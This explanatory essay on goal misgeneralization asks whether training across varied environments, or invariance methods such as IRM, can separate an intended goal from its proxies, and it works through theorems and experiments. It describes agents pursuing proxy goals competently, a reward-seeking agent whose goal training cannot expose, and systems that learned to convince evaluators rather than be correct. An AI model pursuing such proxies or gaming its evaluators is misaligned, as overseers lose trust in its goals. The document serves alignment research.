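# Can training across varied environments prevent goal misgeneralization? What the failures of invariance learning imply

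## What is goal misgeneralization, and why might varied training prevent it?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system earns high reward in training and keeps its skills in new situations, but uses them there to pursue something its designers did not intend. It can happen whenever two different goals lead to the same behaviour during training, because the reward then does not favour one over the other. An obvious remedy is to train in many different settings, so that the two goals eventually lead to different behaviour and only the intended one keeps earning reward. Statisticians and researchers on classifiers have worked on nearly the same idea, called invariance learning, since about 2015, and have learned a good deal about when it fails.

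### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

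In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, and the *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An *environment* here is one setting in which developers gather training data or experience, such as a hospital, a kind of task, or the family of CoinRun levels with the coin on the right. (Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word for the whole game.) In a *distribution shift*, such as moving the coin, the situations that occur or the way their features go together change between training and later use. Reaching the coin is the *intended goal*, and reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, which produces the same or nearly the same behaviour in training but not everywhere.

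Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show how goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence within a single system. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it became incompetent and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans ahead and the part of it that evaluates outcomes is biased, a better model of how the world responds only makes it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Methods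 that improve generalization overall may therefore fail to help with goal misgeneralization, or may make its effects worse.

The reward was not wrong either, since CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from goal misspecification, where the stated objective is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. Better feedback can, at least in principle, fix that sort of fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralization can occur even with a perfectly specified goal. One system can have both faults at once.

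The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour in the new setting: the agent is optimizing some reward function, or it is a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing. They count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation makes it more probable on average and the intended reward is low. Shah and colleagues do not restrict their definition to reinforcement learning, and they add the condition that the system must be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would produce the right behaviour. They use "goal" to describe behaviour and do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

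In small systems, agents seem to choose in an orderly way outside training rather than simply break down. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in toy mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Training had not specified how the agents should choose between them. The experimenters then gave each object a single score. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often.

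### What kind of variety?

Langosco and colleagues identify two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it memorizes action sequences that are useless elsewhere. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak, and almost any realistic task meets them. Which goal the agent learns then depends largely on which is easier to learn. Proxies are often easier because they rest on simpler features or are rewarded more frequently.

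Varied training does not necessarily remove the first precondition. CoinRun's levels had different layouts and obstacles, which taught the agent to run and jump anywhere but left it with the wrong goal. The coin's position relative to the end of the level did not vary, and Langosco and colleagues found that even a small share of levels with randomly placed coins greatly reduced the failure. Such levels belong to a *distinguishing environment*, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended one. How well training on varied environments prevents goal misgeneralization therefore depends on which distinguishing environments it includes.

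### Invariance learning

The same problem occurs in image recognition. Suppose most training photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A classifier can then do well by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses this example to explain how training on several environments can help. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength suggests that a classifier should not rely on it. Grass is a *varying feature* (also called "spurious" or "environmental"), meaning that its relation to the correct answer differs between environments. The animal's shape is an *invariant feature*, whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment.

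*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization, pools the data from all environments and minimizes the average error, or for an agent maximizes the average reward. It therefore favors features that predict well on average, regardless of how much their usefulness varies between environments.

The attempt to use variation across environments began in statistics, as a way to identify causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that interfering with other parts of a system does not change how a target variable depends on its full set of direct causes. They test whether each subset of the available variables has the same relation to the target in all environments, and accept as causes only the variables that every passing subset shares. The procedure is cautious. If the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian,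 every subset passes, including the empty one, so the subsets share no variable and the method names no causes. The method also assumes that nobody has interfered with the target itself.

Testing subsets of variables won't work for photographs, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables and no single pixel causes anything interesting. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which learns the features during training. They illustrate what IRM should achieve with a small example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments. Using both inputs gives smaller errors but puts most of the weight on $X_2$, about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the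 second. Ordinary training uses both inputs. If a later intervention fixes $X_2$ at a million, its prediction will be off by more than 900,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ will be as accurate as before.

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

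Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, and $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first, then $w$. The goal is to choose the features and classifier that minimize the total error over the environments, provided that the classifier is also the best possible one for those features in each environment alone. A representation that retains information about the grass will generally break this condition, because the best weight for grass differs between the two countries.

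This is hard to compute, since each condition is an optimization problem of its own. The practical version, called IRMv1, replaces the conditions with a charge for violating them:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[\,R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, which is how fast the error in environment $e$ would change if one nudged $w$ away from 1. If scaling all the outputs up or down a little would lower the error there, then $w=1$ is not optimal in that environment and the gradient is not zero. The bars and the square make the result positive whenever the gradient is nonzero, whatever its sign. The second term is the *invariance penalty*, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\lambda=0$ the formula is ordinary training, and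 the larger $\lambda$ is, the more predictive power the training will give up for invariance.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a model using shape alone could be expected to reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, far worse than guessing. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that saw only grey images reached 73.0% in the test, so IRM closed most of the gap between ordinary training and a model that could not use colour. This is impressive given that the two training environments differed by only ten percentage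 points, although the task was designed to suit the method.

The paper ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students concede that ordinary training also pushes towards a rule that is perfectly right in every environment, provided the training error is driven to zero across a great many environments. Goals seem to fit this case, because if the reward is correct, a policy that pursues the intended goal well does as well as possible everywhere. The remedy therefore has two versions. The first adds varied environments to ordinary training, and the second also adds an invariance penalty.

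### From features to goals

The hope is that results about features carry over to goals along these lines:

| In a classifier | In an agent | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Reward | 10 for reaching the coin |
| Varying feature | Proxy goal | Get to the right-hand end |
| Invariant feature | Intended goal | Get to the coin |
| Environment | Family of training situations | Levels that share one rule for placing the coin |

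Researchers in both fields have noticed the similarity. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to classifiers' reliance on unreliable features. A student in the IRM dialogue wonders about treating episodes of reinforcement learning as environments to find "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward". Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, developed a related proposal for agents that estimate future reward from experience gathered under their old policies. Those estimates need to hold under a new policy, and invariance across the old ones might help. He wanted agents to learn from less experience and did not address their goals. Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, made the connection to alignment, the effort to have AI systems act as their users intend, and later co-authored the CoinRun paper.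 *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists IRM among the training methods against distribution shift.

All of this is only suggestive, and the table's analogy is loose in places. In the first row, for example, a label gives the right answer, while a reward only scores the answer given.

### The case for invariance in 2026

The fullest recent defence comes from Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors. *Against All Likelihood* argues that developers train language models to produce what is probable given their data, and that probability is the wrong test of truth. If the training text repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model will learn to repeat it, which is correct by the standard of its training. A person would check whether newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias agree. Lopez-Paz therefore proposes a principle: "Frame your question so its answer matches across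 situations." Low training error is weak evidence that a model has learned the right rule, because many rules can fit the same data. A network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error may fail on four digits because it never learned to carry. The publisher's summary of his book, *The Invariance Principle*, describes the aim as AI that matches human performance by following human-like strategies. The hope for agents is very similar, but concerns goals rather than strategies.

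Lopez-Paz grants that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited, which he blames on the difficulty of the optimization and on labels that carry only a few bits each. He also accepts the philosopher Federica Russo's point that no recipe exists for choosing the environments. His new proposal applies the test for invariance when a model is used instead of during training. A user would ask a language model the same question from several perspectives, compare the reasoning, and keep what the answers have in common. The proposal is a sketch, and he notes that a single model's answers are not independent, so errors found throughout its training text would survive the comparison.

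Lopez-Paz also addresses the main counterargument, that scale makes a principle of invariance unnecessary because a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment. He answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so systems always work partly outside their training. That seems right, and it explains why training can never cover every environment, but it doesn't show that an invariance method would make up for the missing ones. Bengio and colleagues cautiously list diversifying the training environment among potentially promising directions, and call alignment an open scientific problem.

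### Where the remedy can fail

The training data may not single out the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals can be told apart by behaviour outside training but not within it, and proves that training under such ambiguity may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. In statistical terms, the goal is not *identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data from the same environments would not determine it uniquely. For example, a million more CoinRun levels with the coin on the right would not help distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

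Even when the data distinguish the goals, the training objective may not enforce the invariance. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found that in a fairly natural linear model, the best solution to the IRM problem fails to recover the invariant predictor more often than it succeeds. In the nonlinear case, they found that IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test data resemble the training data, which one cannot count on. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical penalty used in place of IRM's full conditions can also miss the intended invariance, even on very simple problems, and do worse than ordinary training. An agent trained only on average reward has no such penalty, and may follow the proxy in most environments while handling those where the proxy fails as special cases.

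Finally, the unintended goal may itself be invariant. The other two failures involve proxies that lose reward in some environments, so better environments or a better objective could in principle expose them. A *reward-seeking* agent, however, chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever process gives the reward. In CoinRun it would go to the coin wherever the coin lay, and it would do equally well in any other game its trainers scored correctly. Adding such games to training cannot expose its goal, because it pursues the score in all of them.

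## How many environments, and how different, are needed to separate a goal from its proxies?

Researchers know exactly how many environments are needed for one simple kind of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs more environments than there are varying features. Otherwise, its best solution relies on those features, which correspond to proxies. Later work suggests that how the environments differ matters more than how many there are.

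### The linear theorem

In their model, every example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and two groups of features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean flips sign with the label. The invariant features $z_c$ have the same means $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The $d_e$ varying features $z_e$ have means $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The learner sees only an observation that mixes all the features, as an image does, and knows which environment each example came from. It has unlimited data from each environment, so no failure can be due to too few examples.

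Suppose the mixing is linear and there are $E$ environments. If $E > d_e$ and the environments are "non-degenerate" (which rules out certain coincidences), then every linear representation that meets IRM's condition and predicts anything at all uses none of the varying features, so IRM's best solution is the invariant predictor. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation uses varying features, meets the condition, and makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes error among the representations that meet its condition, so its best solution is then not the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several penalties proposed by others as improvements on IRM.

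The proof constructs a weighted sum of varying features that satisfies IRM's condition. For a single feature with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the best weight in a linear classifier is $2m/v$, and IRM requires this weight to be the same in every environment. A single varying feature normally fails this test, but a weighted sum of several can pass because the change in one feature can cancel the change in another. There are $d_e$ weights to choose, and each environment imposes one equation on them, so a solution exists as long as the equations do not outnumber the weights. Each extra environment removes one degree of freedom, until the only solution gives every varying feature a weight of zero.

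### Two proxies whose changes cancel

For example, suppose two proxies, A and B, and one intended feature all have variance 1. The intended feature always has mean 1, while A and B have means 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. The blend $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ also has variance 1, and its mean is $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$ in both environments.

| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of blend | Blend is right | Intended feature is right |
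|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 98% | 84% |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 98% | 84% |
| Environment 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Deployment | −2 | −1 | −2.12 | 2% | 84% |

With only the first two environments, the blend looks perfectly invariant and predicts far better than the intended feature. IRM would use the blend and the intended feature together, and this combination is right 99% of the time in training. If both proxies reverse at deployment, the combination is right about 7% of the time, and the blend alone about 2%.

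The third environment rules out the blend, because the best weight for it there is zero. No other blend works either, because with equal variances, a blend with weights $a$ and $b$ must have the same mean in every environment. That requires $2a+b=a+2b=a-b$, which holds only when $a=b=0$.

A different third environment might not have ruled out the blend. If the proxies' means had been 1.5 and 1.5, or 3 and 0, the blend's mean would still have been 2.12. The blend would pass in even a thousand added environments if the two means summed to 3 in each. The non-degeneracy condition excludes such coincidences. An exact coincidence is unlikely in practice, but a near coincidence makes the blend almost as hard to rule out. With means of 1.6 and 1.5, the blend's mean moves by only 0.07, compared with 2.12 in the third environment above. Since the data needed to detect a difference in averages grows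 with the inverse square of the difference, detecting the smaller change would take about 900 times as many examples.

The third environment also helps only a method that compares environments. Proxy A has means of 2, 1 and 1 in the three environments, so it is a useful guide in each. A rule that adds A to the intended feature averages about 94% accuracy across the three, compared with 84% for the intended feature alone. Ordinary training would therefore keep using the proxies, even though three environments are enough for IRM to reject them. At deployment, the rule that includes A would be right 24% of the time.

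Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six varying features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy and the varying ones 99.8%, so a learner could do much better in training by using the wrong features. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ordinary training, and both failed badly once the researchers reversed the varying features. With seven or more, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor. Six were occasionally enough, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that is hard for the optimizer to reach. The researchers also had to tune the penalty's weight and the learning rate carefully, since otherwise IRM often ended up with the same solution as ordinary training.

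### Is one more than $d_e$ always the right number?

The original IRM paper contains an earlier and more demanding count. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that invariance carries over from the training environments to all others if there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

of them, again without coincidences. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly how many independent features it keeps. For nine inputs and three invariant features, as in the simulation above, this asks for more than nine environments, where Rosenfeld and colleagues need seven. The gap is much wider for images, because $d$ counts pixels even if a handful of underlying features determine them all. The earlier theorem also gives only a sufficient number, so it does not tell us what happens below it.

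Arjovsky and colleagues called their own theorem pessimistic and observed that two environments were often enough in experiments. Their coloured-digits task fits the later count, which requires more environments than varying features, because it has two environments and only colour varies. Success on that task is therefore weak evidence about tasks with many varying features.

The number of environments needed also depends on the training method. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied a version of the model in which the covariances of the varying features (how they spread and move together) also change at random between environments. Ordinary training and IRM can still fail whenever there are no more environments than varying features. The paper's procedure needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$, the number of varying features, so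 doubling the varying features adds roughly a constant number of environments. In each round, the procedure keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across a small group of environments, then repeats the test on a fresh group. A combination that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

This large saving depends on stronger assumptions. The procedure must be given the number of invariant features, and their distribution for a given label must be the same in every environment, which is more than IRM requires. The covariances must also vary at random, and developers who choose training environments by hand, or generate them all from one template, have no particular reason to expect that. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that when the features mix nonlinearly, a system can appear invariant in training and still follow the varying features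 elsewhere.

### Difference counts for more than number

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how different the environments are with a *separation parameter* $\gamma$. In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is the largest difference in any one varying feature's mean between any two environments. The paper studies a model in which each varying feature equals the label times a strength specific to the environment, plus noise.

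If those strengths are the same everywhere, $\gamma$ is zero and the environments are copies of one another. Every candidate set of features then passes the invariance test, including the wrong ones, and no amount of data will identify the right one. For positive $\gamma$, and some further regularity conditions, there is a critical number of examples per environment:

$$n^*\ \propto\ \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

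Here $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions, $d$ the total number and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of environments. Some method can reliably find the invariant features well above $n^*$, but none can well below it, however much computing it uses. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed, for the same reason as in the near miss above. Doubling the number of environments without changing $\gamma$ halves the data needed from each one, so the total stays the same.

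The formula flatters $\gamma$ a little, because it assumes that the environments vary every direction in the space of proxies. The first two environments of the worked example have $\gamma=1$, which sounds healthy, yet the sum of A and B never changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also form a matrix from the differences between environments,

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')})(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')})^\top$$

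whose smallest eigenvalue measures the variation in the least varied direction. It is 0 for the first two environments of the example and rises to about 1.9 with the third. Their guarantee requires it to be positive, which takes at least one more environment than there are varying dimensions. That is the same count as in the linear theorem, though Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can suffice when the variation has a simpler structure.

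*SplitJEPA*, a method for learning representations from pairs of observations, depends on the same condition. According to *SplitJEPA* (2026), the changes must together span all the varying directions, but no single source of variation has to change all of them. For a robot, different cameras might expose some visual directions and different lighting others. If a direction never changes across the pairs, the method can't distinguish it from invariant content.

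Simulations support the view that how much environments differ matters more than how many there are. Zhou and colleagues generated data with twenty features, four of them invariant, in four environments. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, the rate expected from random picking, to 100%. Ten times as much data raised the share from 70% to 100%. Four environments were enough here despite sixteen varying features, presumably because the methods only had to choose among the original features, not rule out every possible blend of them.

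Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*. They started with one environment, added an exact copy of it, and then added one in which every varying feature had the opposite relation to the outcome. The reversed environment helped their method far more than the copy did. The method did better with three environments of 25 examples each, including the reversed one, than with two identical environments of 50 each, despite having 75 examples in total instead of 100. With a single invariant feature and only identical environments, recovery stayed poor at every sample size they tried. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM's penalty, seems especially sensitive to similarity between environments. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), the errors of all the methods rose as the training environments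 became more alike, and IRMv1 was affected most.

The evidence from images is less clear. On coloured digits, when Zhou and colleagues raised the difference between environments from none to 0.8, accuracy on the worst-off group of examples rose from 54% to 76% for ordinary training and from 61% to 84% for IRM. Increasing the difference between environments therefore added about 22 points, while switching to IRM added about 8. They also report large gains from "high diversity" on two photograph datasets, one of faces and one of birds. However, the low-diversity setting had a misleading correlation of strength 0.9 in all environments, and the high-diversity setting had none. Removing a misleading correlation should help any method, so those gains are weak evidence about the effect of variation between environments.

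### When the data suffice but the search does not

Enough variation makes the invariant features identifiable, but a practical algorithm may still fail to find them. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where trying every candidate would succeed with a moderate amount of data, but no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the problem's size can succeed unless a certain hardness assumption is false. Two well-separated environments are enough for the construction, so more variety would not remove the difficulty.

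The assumption is strong. It posits data in which a hidden combination of a few inputs predicts the label, and this combination can be found by testing every candidate but not by any fast algorithm. The motivation is the planted clique problem, where someone has secretly linked a group of points in a random network to one another and the task is to find the group. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no fast algorithm for groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size. However, Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from the difficulty of planted clique. Confidence in assumptions of this type has also fallen. Researchers using AI systems refuted several central ones within weeks in 2026, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis but not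 the hardness of planted clique, as *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) recounts before refuting another.

A second reason to be careful with the result is that the hard part of the construction is finding anything that predicts the label. The one varying feature that Zhou and colleagues deliberately add is easy to detect, because its covariance with the label differs between environments. So the barrier is weak evidence that proxies are hard to reject once a learner has found both the proxies and the intended feature.

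Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a better-supported hardness result in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide, from the exact covariances in two environments, whether any nonempty set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. A fast algorithm for this problem would therefore show that P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The problem remains hard even when the data determine a unique invariant solution. Both this result and that of Zhou and colleagues concern the worst case, and both papers describe conditions under which fast methods work. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

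### The smallest invariant set

However many environments there are, a test for invariance can pass sets of variables that include more than the causes. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, returned to the older setting in which researchers look for the causes of an outcome by testing which sets of variables predict it in the same way in every environment. Suppose water is the only cause of a plant's growth, leaf size is one of the effects of growth, and pot colour is unrelated. If water predicts growth in the same way everywhere, then so do water and pot colour together, because the colour adds no information once the water is known. Patel proves that any set passes if it contains all the direct causes and none of the outcome's direct or indirect effects. The direct causes alone form the smallest set that passes.

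Even this requires two things of the environments, and either can fail without the other:

- Every set that includes an effect of the outcome must predict differently in at least two environments. If nobody ever prunes the leaves or otherwise disturbs their size, a set with leaf size in it may pass.
- Every set that omits a cause must also predict differently in at least two environments. If all the plants get the same mix of watering everywhere, the empty set passes, and the smallest invariant set leaves out the water.

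People use the loose phrase "sufficiently diverse environments" to cover both conditions. Patel usefully separates them, because they require different experiments. An experimenter has to disturb the outcome's effects to expose the proxies, and vary its causes to show that those causes matter. The mechanism that produces the outcome must stay the same throughout.

Patel checked the claims on simulated data with eight variables, three of them causes, in five environments. The test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added a harmless variable to the true causes, as the theorem predicts. The procedure finds the causes only if it judges dozens of sets correctly, which it did in 38% of runs with 500 examples and 88% with 2,000. These rates come from only eight simulated models, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show that the test can need a lot of data even when the environments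 are well designed. In a larger experiment, Patel weakened and then removed the variation in the causes. The cautious rule of Peters and colleagues, which keeps only the variables that all accepted sets share, then failed safely by returning almost none.

Choosing the smallest set of features that passes is riskier when there are few environments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples with two features where the first feature alone and the pair both pass in two environments. In one example, only the first feature alone still passes after a third environment is added. In another, only the pair still passes, so choosing the smaller set after two environments would have dropped a needed feature.

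### Proxies that nobody can list

To use the linear theorem, a developer has to know $d_e$. Statisticians with a table of twenty variables can at least set an upper bound on it, but there is no such table for the goals of an agent. In CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end, the possible proxies include moving right, reaching the wall, getting as far as possible from the start, and any mixture of these that earns reward. Because a developer cannot count the proxies, they cannot check whether they have enough environments to satisfy the inequality. The theorem's model has noisy labels and may not fit an agent with a correct reward, but this difficulty does not depend on the noise.

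Counting levels can also overstate the number of environments, since ten thousand levels that share one rule for placing the coin are a single environment with respect to the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues could add the missing variety because they already knew which proxy to look for.

Training cannot rule out a proxy that stays the same in every environment. If the coin is round and yellow in every level, moving it will not distinguish an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues round yellow objects. In the terms of the worked example, such a proxy is a direction in which the matrix $\mathcal F$ is exactly zero, and its contribution to the agent's behaviour looks as stable as that of the intended goal.

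Measuring the diversity of environments is of limited help. Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating how much each feature's correlation with the label in a trained network ranges across environments, then taking the median over all features. On their image datasets, higher medians were associated with better accuracy on the worst-off group, and they sensibly advise collecting more varied environments when the median is low. But a single proxy that stays constant will barely affect a median over many features. Looking at each feature separately would not be enough to identify the proxy either, because a feature with a constant correlation could be a proxy that nobody varied or what the designers wanted.

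Developers can still rule out proxies they have not thought of by randomizing colours, shapes, positions, lighting and level length independently, which breaks every proxy that depends on one of those things. They then need to list what to vary, which is easier than listing possible goals. That list leaves out whatever all the training situations have in common, including things so constant that nobody thinks of them as features.

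## Why can a system pass an invariance check in training and still follow the proxy?

An invariance check measures how a system behaves on its training data, so passing it does not guarantee that the system ignores the proxy. The failures below can occur even when the training environments outnumber the varying features, which was enough in the linear model. A system may ignore the proxy near its training data and follow it elsewhere. It may also fit the training data so closely that no errors remain for the check to compare. The penalty used in practice is weaker than the principle behind it, so some predictors that use the proxy incur no penalty.

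### Invariant near the training data and nowhere else

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the number of training environments alone gives no protection once the features can mix nonlinearly. Their data again have invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ varying features $z_e$ with means $\mu_e$, but the observation can now be any function of the features that loses no information, and the learner can use any representation. They then constructed a predictor that appears invariant in training but is not actually invariant.

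Suppose the varying features have variance 1. The examples from each environment form two clusters in the space of varying features, one around $\mu_e$ for the label $+1$ and one around $-\mu_e$ for the label $-1$. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around each centre, with $\epsilon$ a little above 1. In many dimensions, nearly all the points of such a cluster lie at a distance close to $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its centre, so the balls contain almost all the training data. The representation hides the varying features inside the balls and reveals them outside:

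$$\Phi_\epsilon(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ lies in one of the balls}\\ (z_c,\,z_e) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A single classifier then uses the weights that ordinary training would choose. Inside the balls, the varying features are zero, so their weights have no effect and the predictor is exactly the best invariant one. Outside the balls, the predictor is exactly the one ordinary training would produce, so it also uses the proxies.

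The share of training examples that fall outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}$$

With $d_e=1000$ and $\epsilon=1.5$, the exponent is $-31.25$ and the bound on the share is about 3 in $10^{14}$. A data set of a trillion examples would most likely contain none that reveal the difference. The trick needs many varying features, though, because with only 100 of them and the same $\epsilon$, the bound rises to about 4%.

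The invariance penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so in the larger example it would be negligible even with a weight of a million. On the rare examples outside the balls, the predictor also has more information than the invariant one, so its average error is slightly lower. Training that minimizes error plus penalty may therefore select this predictor instead of the invariant one.

If a new environment's mean lies far enough from every training centre, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor relies on the proxies. The theorem requires a distance of more than $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ plus a margin, but a direct calculation suggests that a smaller distance is enough. Suppose the new mean differs from the nearest centre by one standard deviation in each of 1,000 features. The squared distance from a typical new example to that centre is then about 2,000,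 of which 1,000 comes from noise and 1,000 from the shift. The ball covers only squared distances up to 1,500, so the example falls outside it.

The predictor does worst when the correlations reverse. If the proxies were reasonably predictive in every training environment, and their reversed signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant features, the predictor is wrong on more than 97.5% of new examples, minus a small correction for those that still land inside a ball. This failure requires a new environment that is both reversed and away from all the training clusters. A reversed blend of several training environments can meet both conditions, but an exact mirror image of one cannot, because the ball around $-\mu_e$ already covers it.

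In the linear model, each new environment removed a degree of freedom from the solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that this is not true in the nonlinear case, because the construction only needs another pair of balls for each new environment. Training environments that roughly covered the space of possible environments would solve the problem, but ordinary training would then be expected to do just as well. Other penalties also fail to rule out the same predictor. A popular one penalizes the variance of the error rate across environments. The constructed predictor differs from the invariant one on at most a share $p_\epsilon$ of the data, so this variance cannot exceed $p_\epsilon^2/4$.

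The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training finds it. Whether real networks learn anything similar is an empirical question, which the next section covers. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath and colleagues (2021), also points out that the environments in this construction barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where each of them lies. This would be harder if the environments shared many of their situations.

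Invariance can also fail outside the training region because the world changes there, rather than because of a trick in the predictor. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous family of environments in which a digit's shape and colour both help predict its label. Along the first quarter of the family, shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time, and only colour's reliability varies. Further along, colour's reliability stays fixed and shape's error rate rises. A learner could train on infinitely many environments from the first quarter, correctly find that shape is invariant across all of them, and still be wrong about the rest.

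They also prove that almost any two different environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family, under two conditions. The inputs must take finitely many values, and the probabilities must change so regularly along the family that any small stretch determines the rest (such functions are called analytic). The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about environments nobody has seen, which the training data cannot confirm.

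### When the model fits everything, the penalty vanishes

Let $R(w)$ be the error in one environment after multiplying the system's output by $w$, and $g$ its gradient at $w=1$, so that the practical penalty there is $g^2$. Let $L$ be a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Changing $w$ by $-g/L$ lowers the error by at least $g^2/2L$, and the error cannot fall below zero:

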